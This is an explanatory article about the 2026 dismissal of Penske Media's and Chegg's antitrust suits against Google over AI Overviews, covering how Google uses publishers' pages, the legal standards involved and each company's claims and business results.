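# The Dismissal of Penske Media's and Chegg's Antitrust Suits Against Google over AI Overviews (2026)

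## Background: how Google uses publishers' pages, and what antitrust law asks

On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court in Washington dismissed two antitrust suits against Google, one by Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and one by Chegg, an education technology company. Both companies objected to Google using their web pages, without payment, for the AI-written answers in its search results. Mehta held that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Reuters, quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

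Mehta ruled on the complaints alone, before any trial. Google uses its copy of a web page for several purposes, and the publishers object to only some of them.

### One article, several uses

When *Variety* posts a film review, nobody can find it through Google until Google has crawled the page, meaning that its automated program, Googlebot, has fetched a copy. Google then stores the copy in its index, from which it draws search results. When someone searches for the film, Google ranks the matching pages and lists each as a link with a title and usually a snippet, a line or two of the page's text. A reader who clicks the link goes to *Variety*'s site, where Penske can show advertisements or sell a subscription. Such visits are called search referral traffic.

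Google doesn't pay publishers to copy their pages or charge them for the readers it sends. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, describes Google in this older arrangement as an intermediary between readers and publishers. The arrangement was lopsided well before AI. Two small newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, alleged in a related suit, which Mehta dismissed in March 2026, that Google supplies 95% of the traffic publishers get from search engines. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in that case, *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*, the next-largest search engine for Emmerich, DuckDuckGo, accounted for 0.17%. Before AI Overviews, Google was also already answering some queries on the results page itself, with boxes such as Featured Snippets that show a passage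 from someone's site.

AI Overviews, which Google introduced in 2024, go further. Much of what the public knows about how they work comes from testimony in the government's antitrust case, *United States v. Google*, which Mehta summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. Google runs the search, then passes the results to a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model, a custom version of Google's Gemini, writes a summary, which Google puts at the top of the page with links to relevant sources. Google shows an overview only when its relevance and quality signals suggest that the overview would add something to the page. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that she expected the share of queries with an overview to keep growing.

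AI Mode, which is newer, is a separate mode within Search for people who want to explore a subject further. Google found early on that they typed longer questions there than in ordinary search. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the court that he expected AI Mode to become a deeper part of the product.

Google's model can already write, but Google still needs the review because a language model stops learning when its training ends. In the remedies opinion's example, a model with data up to October 2024 cannot answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months. Models also produce false statements, most readily about obscure subjects. The usual remedy for both problems is grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up current pages relevant to the question and gives the model their text along with the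 question. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, told the court that the model reads the ten links a search would have returned and composes an answer from them. An AI answer can therefore use *Variety*'s review on the day it is published, even if no model has ever trained on it. This use is probably more sensitive for news publishers than training, since much of the value of what they sell lies in its being new.

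Training is the slower route. Engineers give a model enormous amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, and adjust its parameters until its predictions reflect the text. Google trains Gemini on a dataset it calls the Google Common Corpus, whose pages come from a repository named Docjoins. The main collection in Docjoins consists of public documents that Googlebot has visited at least once in the last few months, so the visit that puts the review into the search index can also put it into the training data. A second round of training, called fine-tuning, uses narrower material to prepare the model for particular tasks such as answering questions. Google also uses publishers' content to fine-tune the models inside Search.

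Google looks up pages each time it grounds an answer, so a publisher who withdraws a page can expect it to drop out of later answers. But withdrawing a page does not undo any training already done on it, and the newspapers in the *Helena* case complained that they could not revoke what Google had already used.

### What a publisher could switch off

While the suits were pending, publishers had some control over how Google used their pages, but they had no setting that would keep a page out of AI results and leave it fully visible in ordinary search results.

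The most sweeping option was the robots.txt file, a short text file in which a site's owner tells crawlers where they may go. Using it to block Googlebot kept new articles out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, but also out of Search. Google defends this bundling on engineering grounds. *AI features and your website*, its guidance for site owners, describes AI as integral to how Search functions, so that one rule for Googlebot governs both. A related tag, noindex, lets Google fetch a page but keeps it out of the results, with much the same commercial effect. Mehta did not regard a full block as a realistic option for a publisher that depends on visits from Google.

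Google-Extended was a narrower setting. It let a publisher stay in Search while refusing to let Google train its general-purpose Gemini models on the publisher's pages or use those pages to ground answers in the Gemini chatbot app and in Vertex AI, a product Google sells to outside developers. The setting did not apply to the AI features inside Search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that a publisher using it could not stop Google from fine-tuning its Search models on the publisher's content or from showing that content in AI Overviews.

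Accounts differ on whether publishers who used Google-Extended to opt out of AI training and grounding lost their place among the top links. The *Helena* newspapers alleged that they did. Mehta repeated the allegation in March 2026 because he had to accept it as true at that stage of the case. His remedies opinion, which he wrote after hearing witnesses, describes Google-Extended but mentions no such penalty.

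Publishers could also limit the snippets Google showed from their pages. The nosnippet tag removes the text preview from a page's search listing, max-snippet caps its length, and data-nosnippet covers only a marked part of the page. These tags predate AI Overviews, but Google extended them. By March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025), nosnippet applied to every form of search result and stopped Google from using the page as a direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode. In its advice on doing well in AI results, Google (2025) told site owners that stricter settings would limit how their content appeared there.

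A publisher could keep an article's text out of an AI Overview and still appear in the index, but its link would have no preview, while rivals' links would. The *Helena* plaintiffs alleged that Google also ranked such pages lower. "Direct input" refers only to the use of a page when generating an answer, and the other controls apply to training.

Some common descriptions of the publishers' position leave out this middle option. Mehta wrote in 2025 that a publisher using Google-Extended could avoid AI Overviews only by refusing to be crawled at all, and did not discuss the snippet tags in that passage. Singh writes that any publisher who wants to appear in Google's index must also permit AI training and grounding. That is too broad about both training and grounding, given what Google-Extended and nosnippet could do. It is more accurate to say that every control that applied to the AI answers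 in Search also took something away from the publisher's ordinary listing. Google did not begin testing a separate switch for those answers until June 2026, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

### The Sherman Act in outline

Google's use of publishers' pages could be unfair without being illegal. Penske and Chegg sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which Congress passed in 1890.

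Section 1 of the Act covers agreements that restrain trade, so a company acting alone does not violate it. Tying and reciprocal dealing claims often arise under Section 1. In tying, a seller supplies one product only to buyers who also take a second, separate product. In reciprocal dealing, a company buys from or supplies another only if the other does the same in return. Penske argued that Google engaged in reciprocal dealing by making search traffic conditional on the supply of content for AI.

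Section 2 covers monopolization and can apply to a single firm. According to Moran's *"New Discoveries" at too High a Cost*, a law review comment on Penske's suit, courts require that the defendant has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it acquired or maintained that power willfully. Lawyers usually fight hardest over the second requirement. A company that dominates a market because people prefer its products does not violate US law. The offence is gaining or keeping a monopoly through conduct that excludes rivals instead of by competing on merit. When a firm uses such conduct to protect a monopoly it already has, the offence is usually called monopoly maintenance.

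Both elements depend on how the market is defined. Google's share of general search in the United States is close to 90%. That is far above 50%, the share at which a company should start to worry about Section 2, according to a practitioners' guide that Moran cites. Google's share of a broader market, such as all the ways people look for information, would be smaller.

A private company that sues must also have antitrust standing. It must have suffered the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, usually in the market where the defendant restrained competition. A loss caused by a monopolist's misconduct is not enough by itself. For example, if a monopolist's unlawful contracts shut out a rival, the rival can normally sue, but a landlord who loses the rival as a tenant normally cannot.

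### What a motion to dismiss tests

Google won on a motion to dismiss, before there was any evidence. A defendant can file this motion before handing over any documents if it thinks the complaint fails in law. The judge then takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, reads them in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. Mehta set out this test in the *Helena* opinion, drawing on the Supreme Court decisions *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009).

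The presumption covers only facts. If a publisher writes that Googlebot copied its articles and that visits from Google then fell by a third, the judge has to accept it. The judge does not have to accept that Google thereby "coerced an unlawful exchange", which is a legal conclusion the plaintiff must support with facts, or any inference that the stated facts do not support. This distinction decided *Twombly*, which was also an antitrust case. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territory, and cited the fact that none of them had entered. The Supreme Court held that similar behaviour, with nothing more to suggest an agreement, did not amount to a claim under Section 1.

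Courts test complaints this early partly because of cost. If a case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side must produce documents and make witnesses available for questioning. This can be very expensive in antitrust cases. The Supreme Court said in *Twombly* that trial judges may insist on some specificity before letting a case of that size proceed, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the point in *Helena*.

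Mehta had to assume that the facts the publishers alleged about lost traffic were true, so a dismissal on this basis is little evidence of whether AI Overviews have hurt them. He ruled on whether those facts, if true, broke the law the publishers invoked. He found that the complaints described neither a real agreement to trade content for traffic nor two separate products that Google had tied together.

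### The government's case: *United States v. Google*

Penske and Chegg could build on earlier government cases against Google. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and other states, led by Colorado, brought a parallel case. Unlike the publishers' suits, which Mehta also heard, these cases went through a full trial. In August 2024 he ruled that Google held a monopoly and had violated Section 2 to keep it.

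For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars under contracts that made its search engine the default on their products. Because most people never change a default, rivals could not collect the volume of queries a search engine needs to improve, and potential entrants had little reason to invest. Mehta found that Google had used these contracts to unlawfully maintain two monopolies, one in general search and one in the text advertisements that run beside search results.

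Mehta's ruling gave the publishers half of a Section 2 case, a finding that Google held monopoly power in general search. But he condemned Google's dealings with distributors such as Apple and Samsung, and made no finding that it broke the law in its dealings with websites. Anyone challenging Google's use of web pages would have to show separately that it was unlawful.

In his remedies ruling of 2 September 2025, Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for Search, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He ordered it to share parts of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms. The judgment runs for six years, and a technical committee helps to enforce it. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also let it keep paying for default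 placement under non-exclusive deals, because a ban would have hurt the companies that receive the money.

No witness at the original trial had called AI chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote that the proceedings had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about search itself. To that end, the government asked for two measures on publishers' content. One would have banned agreements that gave Google exclusive access to a publisher's material or guaranteed it terms at least as good as any rival's. The other would have let publishers opt out product by product, so that *Variety*, for example, could have stayed in the search index while refusing to let Google train a model on its reviews. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a trade body for publishers, had urged the court in a brief to extend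 any selective opt-out to AI.

Mehta rejected both. He found no evidence that Google had made an exclusive deal with any publisher. He was sympathetic on opt-outs, accepting that publishers were losing traffic to AI answers and had little choice but to let Google crawl them. But he declined to order an opt-out for two reasons. First, the court had heard about Google's settings but had received "no testimony from a single publisher". Second, even with better evidence, an opt-out would not have fitted the violation, which lay in contracts with distributors.

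The first of these reasons is a gap that a later plaintiff might fill. The second could be read as an invitation to bring a different case, though Mehta did not put it that way. Publishers disliked the decision. Marc McCollum of Raptive, which represents more than 6,000 independent publishers, called it "a big win for Google" in Digiday's *Media Briefing*, and an unnamed media executive thought it was a cop-out to describe the harm without offering a solution. Penske filed its complaint ten days after the ruling.

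The government's case is now on appeal. Mehta settled the wording of the judgment on 5 December 2025 in a further U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It wants the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to throw out the whole finding, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Google disputes how Mehta defined the search market, whether its browser agreements were exclusive and whether they harmed competition. It also objects to sharing data with rivals and to the inclusion of AI products in the remedy.

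The government has cross-appealed Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, it defends the monopoly finding and argues that he applied the wrong legal framework to the payments. It does not seek to revive the publisher opt-out in the cross-appeal. No date for oral argument had been set when it filed, though the two sides had jointly asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A government win would not change publishers' control over AI use under Mehta's ruling, but a Google win on monopoly power would remove the finding that any publisher's case against it most naturally builds on.

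## Penske Media's case: Google forced publishers to supply AI content for free

Penske says publishers used to let Google copy their pages in exchange for readers, but Google has changed the terms. According to Penske, a publisher who wants those readers must now also supply material for Google's AI for free, and the AI often answers readers' questions before they visit the publisher's site. Penske argues that only a monopolist could impose such terms.

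### The company and its filings

Penske Media was founded in 2003, but several of its titles are far older, including *Billboard* (1894) and *Variety* (1905). According to Penske Media Corporation's *Complaint* (2025), the company owns more than 25 print and digital brands, employs nearly 800 people in publishing and reaches over 120 million people a month in the United States.

Much of what Penske publishes online is free to read, so the company depends on visits for its income. Advertisers usually pay for each time their ads appear. Retailers pay a commission when, for instance, a reader of *Rolling Stone*'s guide to wireless earbuds follows a link to Amazon and buys a pair. Subscriptions also depend on visits, because people often sample a site before they pay for it.

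Penske and 14 of its subsidiaries sued on 12 September 2025, in the court where Mehta had just ruled on remedies against Google. The suit addressed, at least in theory, both of his reasons for refusing to order an opt-out, since a publisher was now offering its own facts and the alleged offence was Google's treatment of publishers.

Copyright claims against AI companies had recently fared badly. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic had not broken the law by training its Claude chatbot on copyrighted books, and a suit by authors against Meta failed a week later (CJR, 2025). In its antitrust suit, Penske objects to the condition Google attached to search traffic, and that objection would stand even if anyone could lawfully train a model on *Variety*.

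Google first moved to dismiss on 6 November 2025, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC (1:25-cv-03192)*. Penske then amended its complaint. The main addition was a claim that Google ties its search engine to AI Overviews, reported on 4 December in MLex's *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025). Google moved to dismiss again on 12 January 2026. MLex's *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (2026) quotes Google's objection that the amended complaint addressed "none of the dispositive defects" Google had pointed out.

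Penske replied on 12 February with a long brief, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026). Its lawyers signed it on behalf of ten companies, down from the original 15. The brief defends every claim and is the best guide to how Penske wanted the court to see the case.

### The "fundamental fair exchange"

In a 2020 blog post about news, Google described a "fundamental fair exchange between Google and the web," in which Google crawls and links to sites and the sites get free visits they can make money from through advertising, affiliate links or subscriptions. Penske quotes the post to show that Google, too, saw crawling as one half of a trade.

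Penske Media Corporation describes a search engine as trading with three groups. Users give their attention in exchange for results, advertisers pay money for some of that attention, and publishers supply content in exchange for visits. On this view, Google sells search referral traffic to publishers, even though no money changes hands. Much of the case depends on this description, because a claim of reciprocal dealing requires two parties that deal with each other. Google denies that it ever promised anyone traffic.

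Penske doubts that the old exchange was fair. Google earned $146 billion in advertising revenue in 2021 from searches that depend on publishers' pages, and paid publishers nothing for indexing those pages. Penske sees this price of zero as a sign of monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down what its suppliers earn. Publishers tolerated the arrangement because they valued the visits Google sent them. Penske wrote that with AI Overviews, it went "from barely tolerable to intolerably exploitative".

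The two descriptions are somewhat at odds. Penske opens its February brief by accusing Google of shattering a longstanding bargain, which suggests that the deal was once good, but its argument about buyer power implies that the deal never was. The bargain helps Penske show that there was an agreement, and the low price helps it show that Google has been underpaying.

### What Google added to the bargain

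Penske divides the change into two phases. In the first, Google began to show publishers' material on its own pages. Google News started in 2002 and soon carried headlines, pictures and short extracts. The French news agency AFP sued over this, and after a settlement Google licensed AFP's content for a time, starting in 2007. Google later added answer boxes to its main results page, including People Also Ask in 2015. In the second phase, which began in 2023, Google used language models to write the answers.

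Penske says a publisher who wants search traffic must now supply three other things, which SiliconANGLE (2025) summarises as snippets for Google to republish in its results, articles for training its Gemini models, and content for grounding AI Overviews. Penske argues that each is a separate product with its own market because other companies buy them separately. For example, when *The Washington Post* announced a deal with OpenAI in April 2025, it said ChatGPT could display summaries, quotations and links, but did not mention training. Payment terms also differ. Perplexity, an AI search company, has offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers cite them, while some training deals have involved a flat fee.

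Penske also uses these deals to argue that without its monopoly, Google would have to pay publishers too, or they would block its crawler. The Association of American Publishers had identified more than 50 AI licences for text by April 2025, and press reports put OpenAI's agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer at tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT gave Penske's argument some support at the remedies hearing, when he testified that OpenAI lacks Google's leverage over publishers because it sends them less traffic. But the deals show only that AI companies will pay for some content, and Penske itself acknowledges that Google's rivals pay "some (but not all)" publishers.

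Penske's screenshots show how the substitution works. In one, an AI Overview paraphrases an article from *WWD*, Penske's fashion daily. The article was the first ordinary result for the query, yet the overview showed no link to it until the user expanded the box. In another, AI Mode repeats most of a *Deadline* report about a new streaming channel, with the link beside it. This example is weaker evidence because the user had asked about the *Deadline* article itself. Penske also cites an AI Overview as an admission that such features save people from clicking through. This is weak evidence because a language model wrote the sentence, possibly without anyone at Google approving it.

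The internal documents released in the government's case are better evidence. In July 2023 Google wrote publicly that publishers should have "choice and control over their content". According to Penske Media Corporation, when Google considered in April 2024 how much choice to give them inside Search, it drew a "hard red line" at letting them opt out of grounding, which it saw as "evolving into a space for monetization". The documents include a recommendation to update the rules "silently", with no public announcement. In one document, the arrangement "is considered a forced choice" for publishers. Penske reads this as Google admitting to coercion. The quoted words don't show who considered it a forced choice, and the writer may have been reporting how publishers felt. Even if so, Google knew that publishers felt trapped and decided to leave things as they were.

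### Why Penske says it cannot leave

Penske Media Corporation could technically block Googlebot, but it says its business could not survive doing so in its current form. It alleges that in recent years almost all of its search traffic, and roughly half of all visits to its websites, came from Google. Penske says it must either let Google use its content for everything or disappear from Google's results, which it calls a "Hobson's Choice", meaning a choice with only one real option.

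Penske also argues that it could not make up the loss elsewhere. Publishers value visits from search engines because those readers are looking for something in particular. Someone scrolling through social media may come across a *Rolling Stone* story only by chance, and a reader who types in the site's address must already know that the site has what they want. In a competitive market, Penske could refuse one search engine's terms and rely on the others for readers, but Google's rivals are too small for that. Other publishers describe the same problem, including the chief executive of People Inc., a magazine company.

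Penske alleges that the partial controls do not help, because publishers who used the nosnippet tag to stay out of Google's answer boxes got even fewer visits than if they had let Google republish their work.

Penske also argues that publishers would be under pressure even if they could opt out without a penalty in the ordinary listings. Suppose *Variety* withdrew its film reviews from AI Overviews but stayed in Search. Google could still write an overview of a film from other magazines' reviews and put it at the top of the page, with links to those magazines. *Variety*'s link would appear below the overview, where fewer people would reach it. Each publisher therefore does better by opting in, whatever the others do, even though all of them might be better off if everyone refused. Penske calls this a race to the bottom. In AI Mode, which has no ordinary results page, a publisher who opted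 out would be invisible.

This argument has become more important since Google began testing a separate switch in June 2026, because it explains why Penske might not be satisfied with one. It also changes the grievance, because if publishers could refuse freely and still felt they had to take part, the pressure would come from where Google places its answers and what competing publishers do, rather than from a condition attached to search traffic. Google says any pressure on Penske is ordinary competition among publishers for attention. Penske replies that the whole industry accepts these terms because Google has a monopoly.

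### What Penske says it has lost

Penske alleges that it lost both the fee Google would have paid for AI content in a competitive market and the revenue from readers who no longer visit its sites.

Its own figures for the second loss are few:

- From late 2024 to early 2025, the share of searches that returned a link to a Penske site and also showed an AI Overview rose to about 20%.
- By the end of 2024, its affiliate revenue from unpaid search results had fallen by more than a third from its peak.
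- Clicks from Google had declined significantly since AI Overviews began, by an amount that the original complaint does not give.

Penske would still have had a good deal to prove at trial. Its most concrete allegation is the fall in affiliate revenue, which Search Engine Land reported as a loss that Penske blames on AI Overviews. In a paragraph about the spread of AI Overviews, Penske a little more cautiously attributes the fall to fewer referrals from Google Search. It does not say when affiliate revenue peaked. AI Overviews reached the general public in the United States only in May 2024, so part of the decline may have come earlier and had other causes, such as a change in how Google ranked product reviews. Penske gives no comparable figure for advertising, which brings in a material part of its digital revenue.

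To fill the gap, Penske relies on outside studies of click rates and on Google's own researchers. In a July 2023 presentation, Marc Najork of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that "[d]irect answers reduce search referral traffic" and make it harder for content providers to earn money. He spoke before the general launch of AI Overviews and described a tendency without measuring it, but his statement is still awkward for Google, which disputes the effect.

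### From a publisher's loss to harm to competition

Penske also had to explain why its loss was a matter for antitrust law. It mainly argues that if Google gets free the content that rivals such as OpenAI or Perplexity must buy, Google can build AI search more cheaply than they can without having better engineering. Penske says this protects Google's search monopoly just when AI might have broken it. Mehta had voiced a similar worry about AI in the remedies case, though that case involved different conduct.

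The other explanation is that people will have fewer and worse articles to read. As visits fall, publishers have less to spend on reporting, and their weaker output brings in still fewer visits. Penske expects this to damage online publishing first and then search, because Google's answers depend on original articles. On this theory, even people who like AI Overviews will eventually be worse off. The theory is plausible, but it depends on many steps, most of which have not happened yet.

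### The claims

Penske turned this account into six kinds of claim, five of them under the Sherman Act:

- **Reciprocal dealing (Sections 1 and 2):** Google supplies search traffic only to publishers who also supply content for republishing, training and grounding.
- **Monopoly maintenance (Section 2):** Google protects its search monopoly by forcing publishers to give it content that some rivals have to buy.
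- **Tying (Section 2):** Google makes people who want its search engine take AI Overviews as well.
- **Monopoly leveraging (Section 2):** Google uses its power in search to gain an advantage in online publishing.
- **Attempted monopolization (Section 2):** Google is trying to take over online publishing and has a dangerous chance of succeeding.
- **Unjust enrichment (state law):** Google has profited from Penske's work and in fairness should pay for it.

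Penske's central claim is reciprocal dealing, which alleges that Google forces publishers to hand over content. Its tying claim alleges that Google also forces AI Overviews on people searching, who cannot use Google without them. Penske added the tying claim about six weeks after a federal court in California allowed the review site Yelp to pursue a similar one against Google, and its brief relies heavily on that decision. The tying claim is in tension with another passage in the brief, where Penske denies that it is treating the existence of AI Overviews as an antitrust violation in itself.

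Attempted monopolization is the most ambitious claim, because Google would have to be close to dominating an online publishing market that, by Penske's account, includes *The New York Times*, Condé Nast and Hearst. Penske's brief calls Google's share of that market significant. As support, Penske estimates that over 80% of searches that show an AI Overview end without a click. That figure measures what people do on Google, and is weak evidence of how much of their reading they do there.

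Copyright law overrides state claims that protect equivalent rights, so Penske limited its unjust enrichment claim to uses that it says copyright does not cover: training that leaves no retrievable copy of an article inside the model, and AI answers that draw on an article without closely resembling it.

### The money and orders Penske sought

Penske did not specify an amount, but it alleged "millions of dollars of harm". It sought damages for both of its alleged losses, the unpaid fees and the lost visits. It asked for these damages to be tripled under the Clayton Act, which lets private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases collect three times their proven losses. For unjust enrichment, it wanted Google to pay a fair price for the content or give up the profits made from it. Penske also asked for its legal costs and a jury trial.

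Penske also sought a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding Google to continue the conduct, but did not specify what Google would have to do instead. Penske had already argued that an opt-out, the obvious remedy for a forced exchange, would not end the coercion as long as AI Overviews stayed at the top of the page. It may have had paid licences in mind, since it said it was open to licensing its content for AI.

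Google wanted the court to dismiss the claims with prejudice, which would have barred Penske Media from filing them again. Penske asked for permission to amend its complaint if the judge found anything missing. It argued that evidence about AI Overviews was still coming out, that the market for AI licences was still developing, and that it had not yet had a chance to revise the tying claim to address Google's objections.

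## Chegg's case: AI answers built from its study material replaced its service

Chegg sued Google on 24 February 2025, more than six months before Penske did. Penske objected that AI Overviews kept readers away from its articles and the advertisements beside them. Chegg had a more direct problem because it sells answers to students and Google had begun providing answers for free.

### How Chegg finds its customers

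Chegg rents and sells textbooks, offers tutoring and runs a subscription service for homework help. It had 3.6 million subscribers in the last quarter of 2024, according to NBC Connecticut's *Chegg sues Google for hurting traffic with AI* (2025), and a collection of 135 million questions and answers on many subjects.

Chegg's existing subscribers can go straight to its site, but students finish courses and graduate, so the company has to keep finding new subscribers. A student stuck on a problem is likely to type it into Google. Chegg said in its complaint that a large part of the revenue it spends on original content depends on referrals from Google. Its chief financial officer, David Longo, later told investors, in remarks published by Chegg (2025), that fewer visits meant fewer new subscribers and fewer sessions in which Chegg could show advertising.

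Suppose a physics student has to work out how high a ball goes if it is thrown straight up at 20 metres per second. Before AI Overviews, she might have searched for the question, clicked on a link to Chegg and found that she had to subscribe to see the worked solution. An AI Overview can give her the solution on the results page. Gravity slows the ball by about 9.8 metres per second every second, so it stops rising after about two seconds. Its average speed on the way up is 10 metres per second, so it rises about 20 metres. She copies this into her homework without visiting Chegg, which has lost a possible subscriber even if the overview links to its page.

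The example also points to a difficulty for Chegg. Because the physics of a thrown ball does not change, a model trained on enough worked problems, whether Google's or ChatGPT's, can solve this one without looking anything up. By contrast, Google's model needs *Variety*'s review to report what the magazine thought of a film that opened yesterday. Training therefore matters more to Chegg's grievance than to a news publisher's, and grounding probably matters less, at least for standard problems.

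### What Chegg alleged

Chegg alleged that Google had included Chegg's questions and answers in the data used to train AI models, which could then generate material that competed with the publishers'. It also provided a screenshot of an AI Overview that borrowed details from a Chegg page without crediting it, while the page appeared lower in the search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Chegg also objected to Google's older Featured Snippets.

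On the day Chegg sued, Nathan Schultz, then its chief executive, told investors that the company was claiming reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance and unjust enrichment. His remarks appear in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued Over AI Overviews For Hurting Traffic & Revenue*. In his view, Google had become an "answer engine".

His account of monopoly maintenance was imprecise. He said Google was using its monopoly power to "muscle out companies like Chegg", but Chegg does not run a search engine and posed no obvious threat to Google's monopoly. When Google first moved to dismiss, in May 2025, it argued that Chegg did not even claim to compete with it, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg’s US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025).

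Chegg also warned of wider damage to original publishing, as Penske later did. In its complaint, quoted by Claims Journal (2025), Chegg predicted a "hollowed-out information ecosystem of little use and unworthy of trust". It asked for damages and an injunction. Like Penske later, it put its loss at "millions of dollars of harm", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Susman Godfrey Lawsuit Alleges Google AI Models Reap Illegal Monopoly Profits* (2025).

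Chegg amended its complaint on 9 June 2025. MLex's *Chegg files amended US monopolization claims against Google over AI* (2025) reports that the new version put more weight on Google's control over how publishers reach readers. Chegg alleged that this control let Google force publishers "to give up access to their content without monetary compensation". Google then, Chegg said, republished parts of the content or had its AI summarise it, and people read the material on Google instead of the publisher's site.

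Google moved to dismiss again in July. Chegg replied in August that it had "no meaningful alternative" because Google had excluded its rivals (quoted in MLex, *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case*, 2025). Penske later made much the same argument about its own websites.

### Chegg's results before and after the suit

Chegg's business was already in serious trouble when it sued. Its shares had peaked at about $113 during the pandemic and were trading at around $1.63 on the day it filed. Its subscriber count had fallen 21% in a year. Revenue fell 14% in 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Edtech Chegg sues Google over alleged loss caused by AI* (2025).

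The next morning the shares were at $1.04, according to PYMNTS's *Chegg Sues Google Over AI-Generated Search Results, Citing Revenue Loss* (2025). Chegg had also released its quarterly results on the day it sued. It forecast revenue of $114 million to $116 million for the next quarter, when analysts had expected $138 million, and said it had hired Goldman Sachs to explore options including a sale of the company. The forecast alone could explain most of the fall, so the fall isn't clear evidence of how investors judged the lawsuit.

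Revenue then fell faster. The most recent figures are in Chegg's (2026) second-quarter results and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), which covers the third quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $143.5 million | −24% | NBC Connecticut |
| Q3 2025 | $78 million | −42% | Chegg |
| Q2 2026 | $51.8 million | −51% | Chegg |
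| Q3 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% | EconoTimes |

Chegg expects revenue of $38 million to $40 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, a little over 25% of its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024.

Almost all of the latest fall in revenue came from the homework business, which answers students' questions. Third-quarter revenue from Academic Services, the division that includes it, halved in a year, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million. Revenue from Chegg Skilling, which offers language learning and job-related courses, fell by only 6%.

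In autumn 2025 Chegg cut nearly 400 jobs and separated its academic business, which it now runs mainly to generate cash, from its skilling business, which it hopes to grow, according to StockStory's *CHGG Q3 Deep Dive* (2025). Dan Rosensweig, who led Chegg before Schultz, is chief executive again. He describes the plan as turning "a homework help company into an employability company", one that helps people find internships and jobs.

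Chegg is now small but solvent. It held $43.6 million in cash and investments at the end of September 2026. A year earlier it held $112 million, according to an *Earnings call transcript* (2025), but it also had debt, which it has since paid off. Net of that debt, it had $49 million, so the decline over the year was modest. Its third-quarter net loss fell to $4.7 million from $17.5 million a year before. But its shares were still only $0.68 in early November, which valued the company at about $74 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026).

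### Was it Google or ChatGPT?

Chegg had blamed AI for its problems well before Google launched AI Overviews. In spring 2023, Rosensweig told investors that students' use of ChatGPT was slowing growth in new customers, and the share price collapsed. He later called himself the "poster child for getting your ass kicked in the public markets by AI".

Some of Chegg's problems predate ChatGPT. In December 2021, almost a year before its release, shareholders sued Chegg, alleging that the company's growth had been a temporary effect of the pandemic. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as settled in 2025, which leaves open whether the shareholders were right. Gizmodo's *Chegg Sues Google, Says AI Search Results Are Killing Its Business* also cites the return to classrooms and complaints on forums such as Reddit that Chegg's solutions were often wrong. By then, Chegg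 had started offering its own AI-assisted answers.

Chegg's subscriber count may have overstated demand for its service by including people who no longer wanted it. In September 2025 Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle a suit by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (Law360, 2025). The agency alleged that Chegg made subscriptions hard to cancel and kept charging some customers who had cancelled.

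Chegg's best evidence against Google is the timing of its traffic losses. Visits from non-subscribers were down 8% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the United States. By January 2025 they were down 49%. Students had been moving to ChatGPT since late 2022, but that gradual shift does not easily explain such a sudden drop, while a change to Google's results page could. When Chegg reported in November 2025 that visits from Google had halved, it blamed both AI tools and its reduced visibility in Google's results.

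Chegg's visits from Google could fall because students search for a problem, read the AI Overview and don't click, or because they ask ChatGPT instead of searching. The overviews are responsible only in the first case. Search data could help separate the two. If Chegg's links appeared in the results as often as before but drew fewer clicks, that would point to the results page as the cause. A fall in the number of relevant searches would suggest that students had gone elsewhere. The suit ended before discovery, so Chegg never had the chance to demand Google's records.

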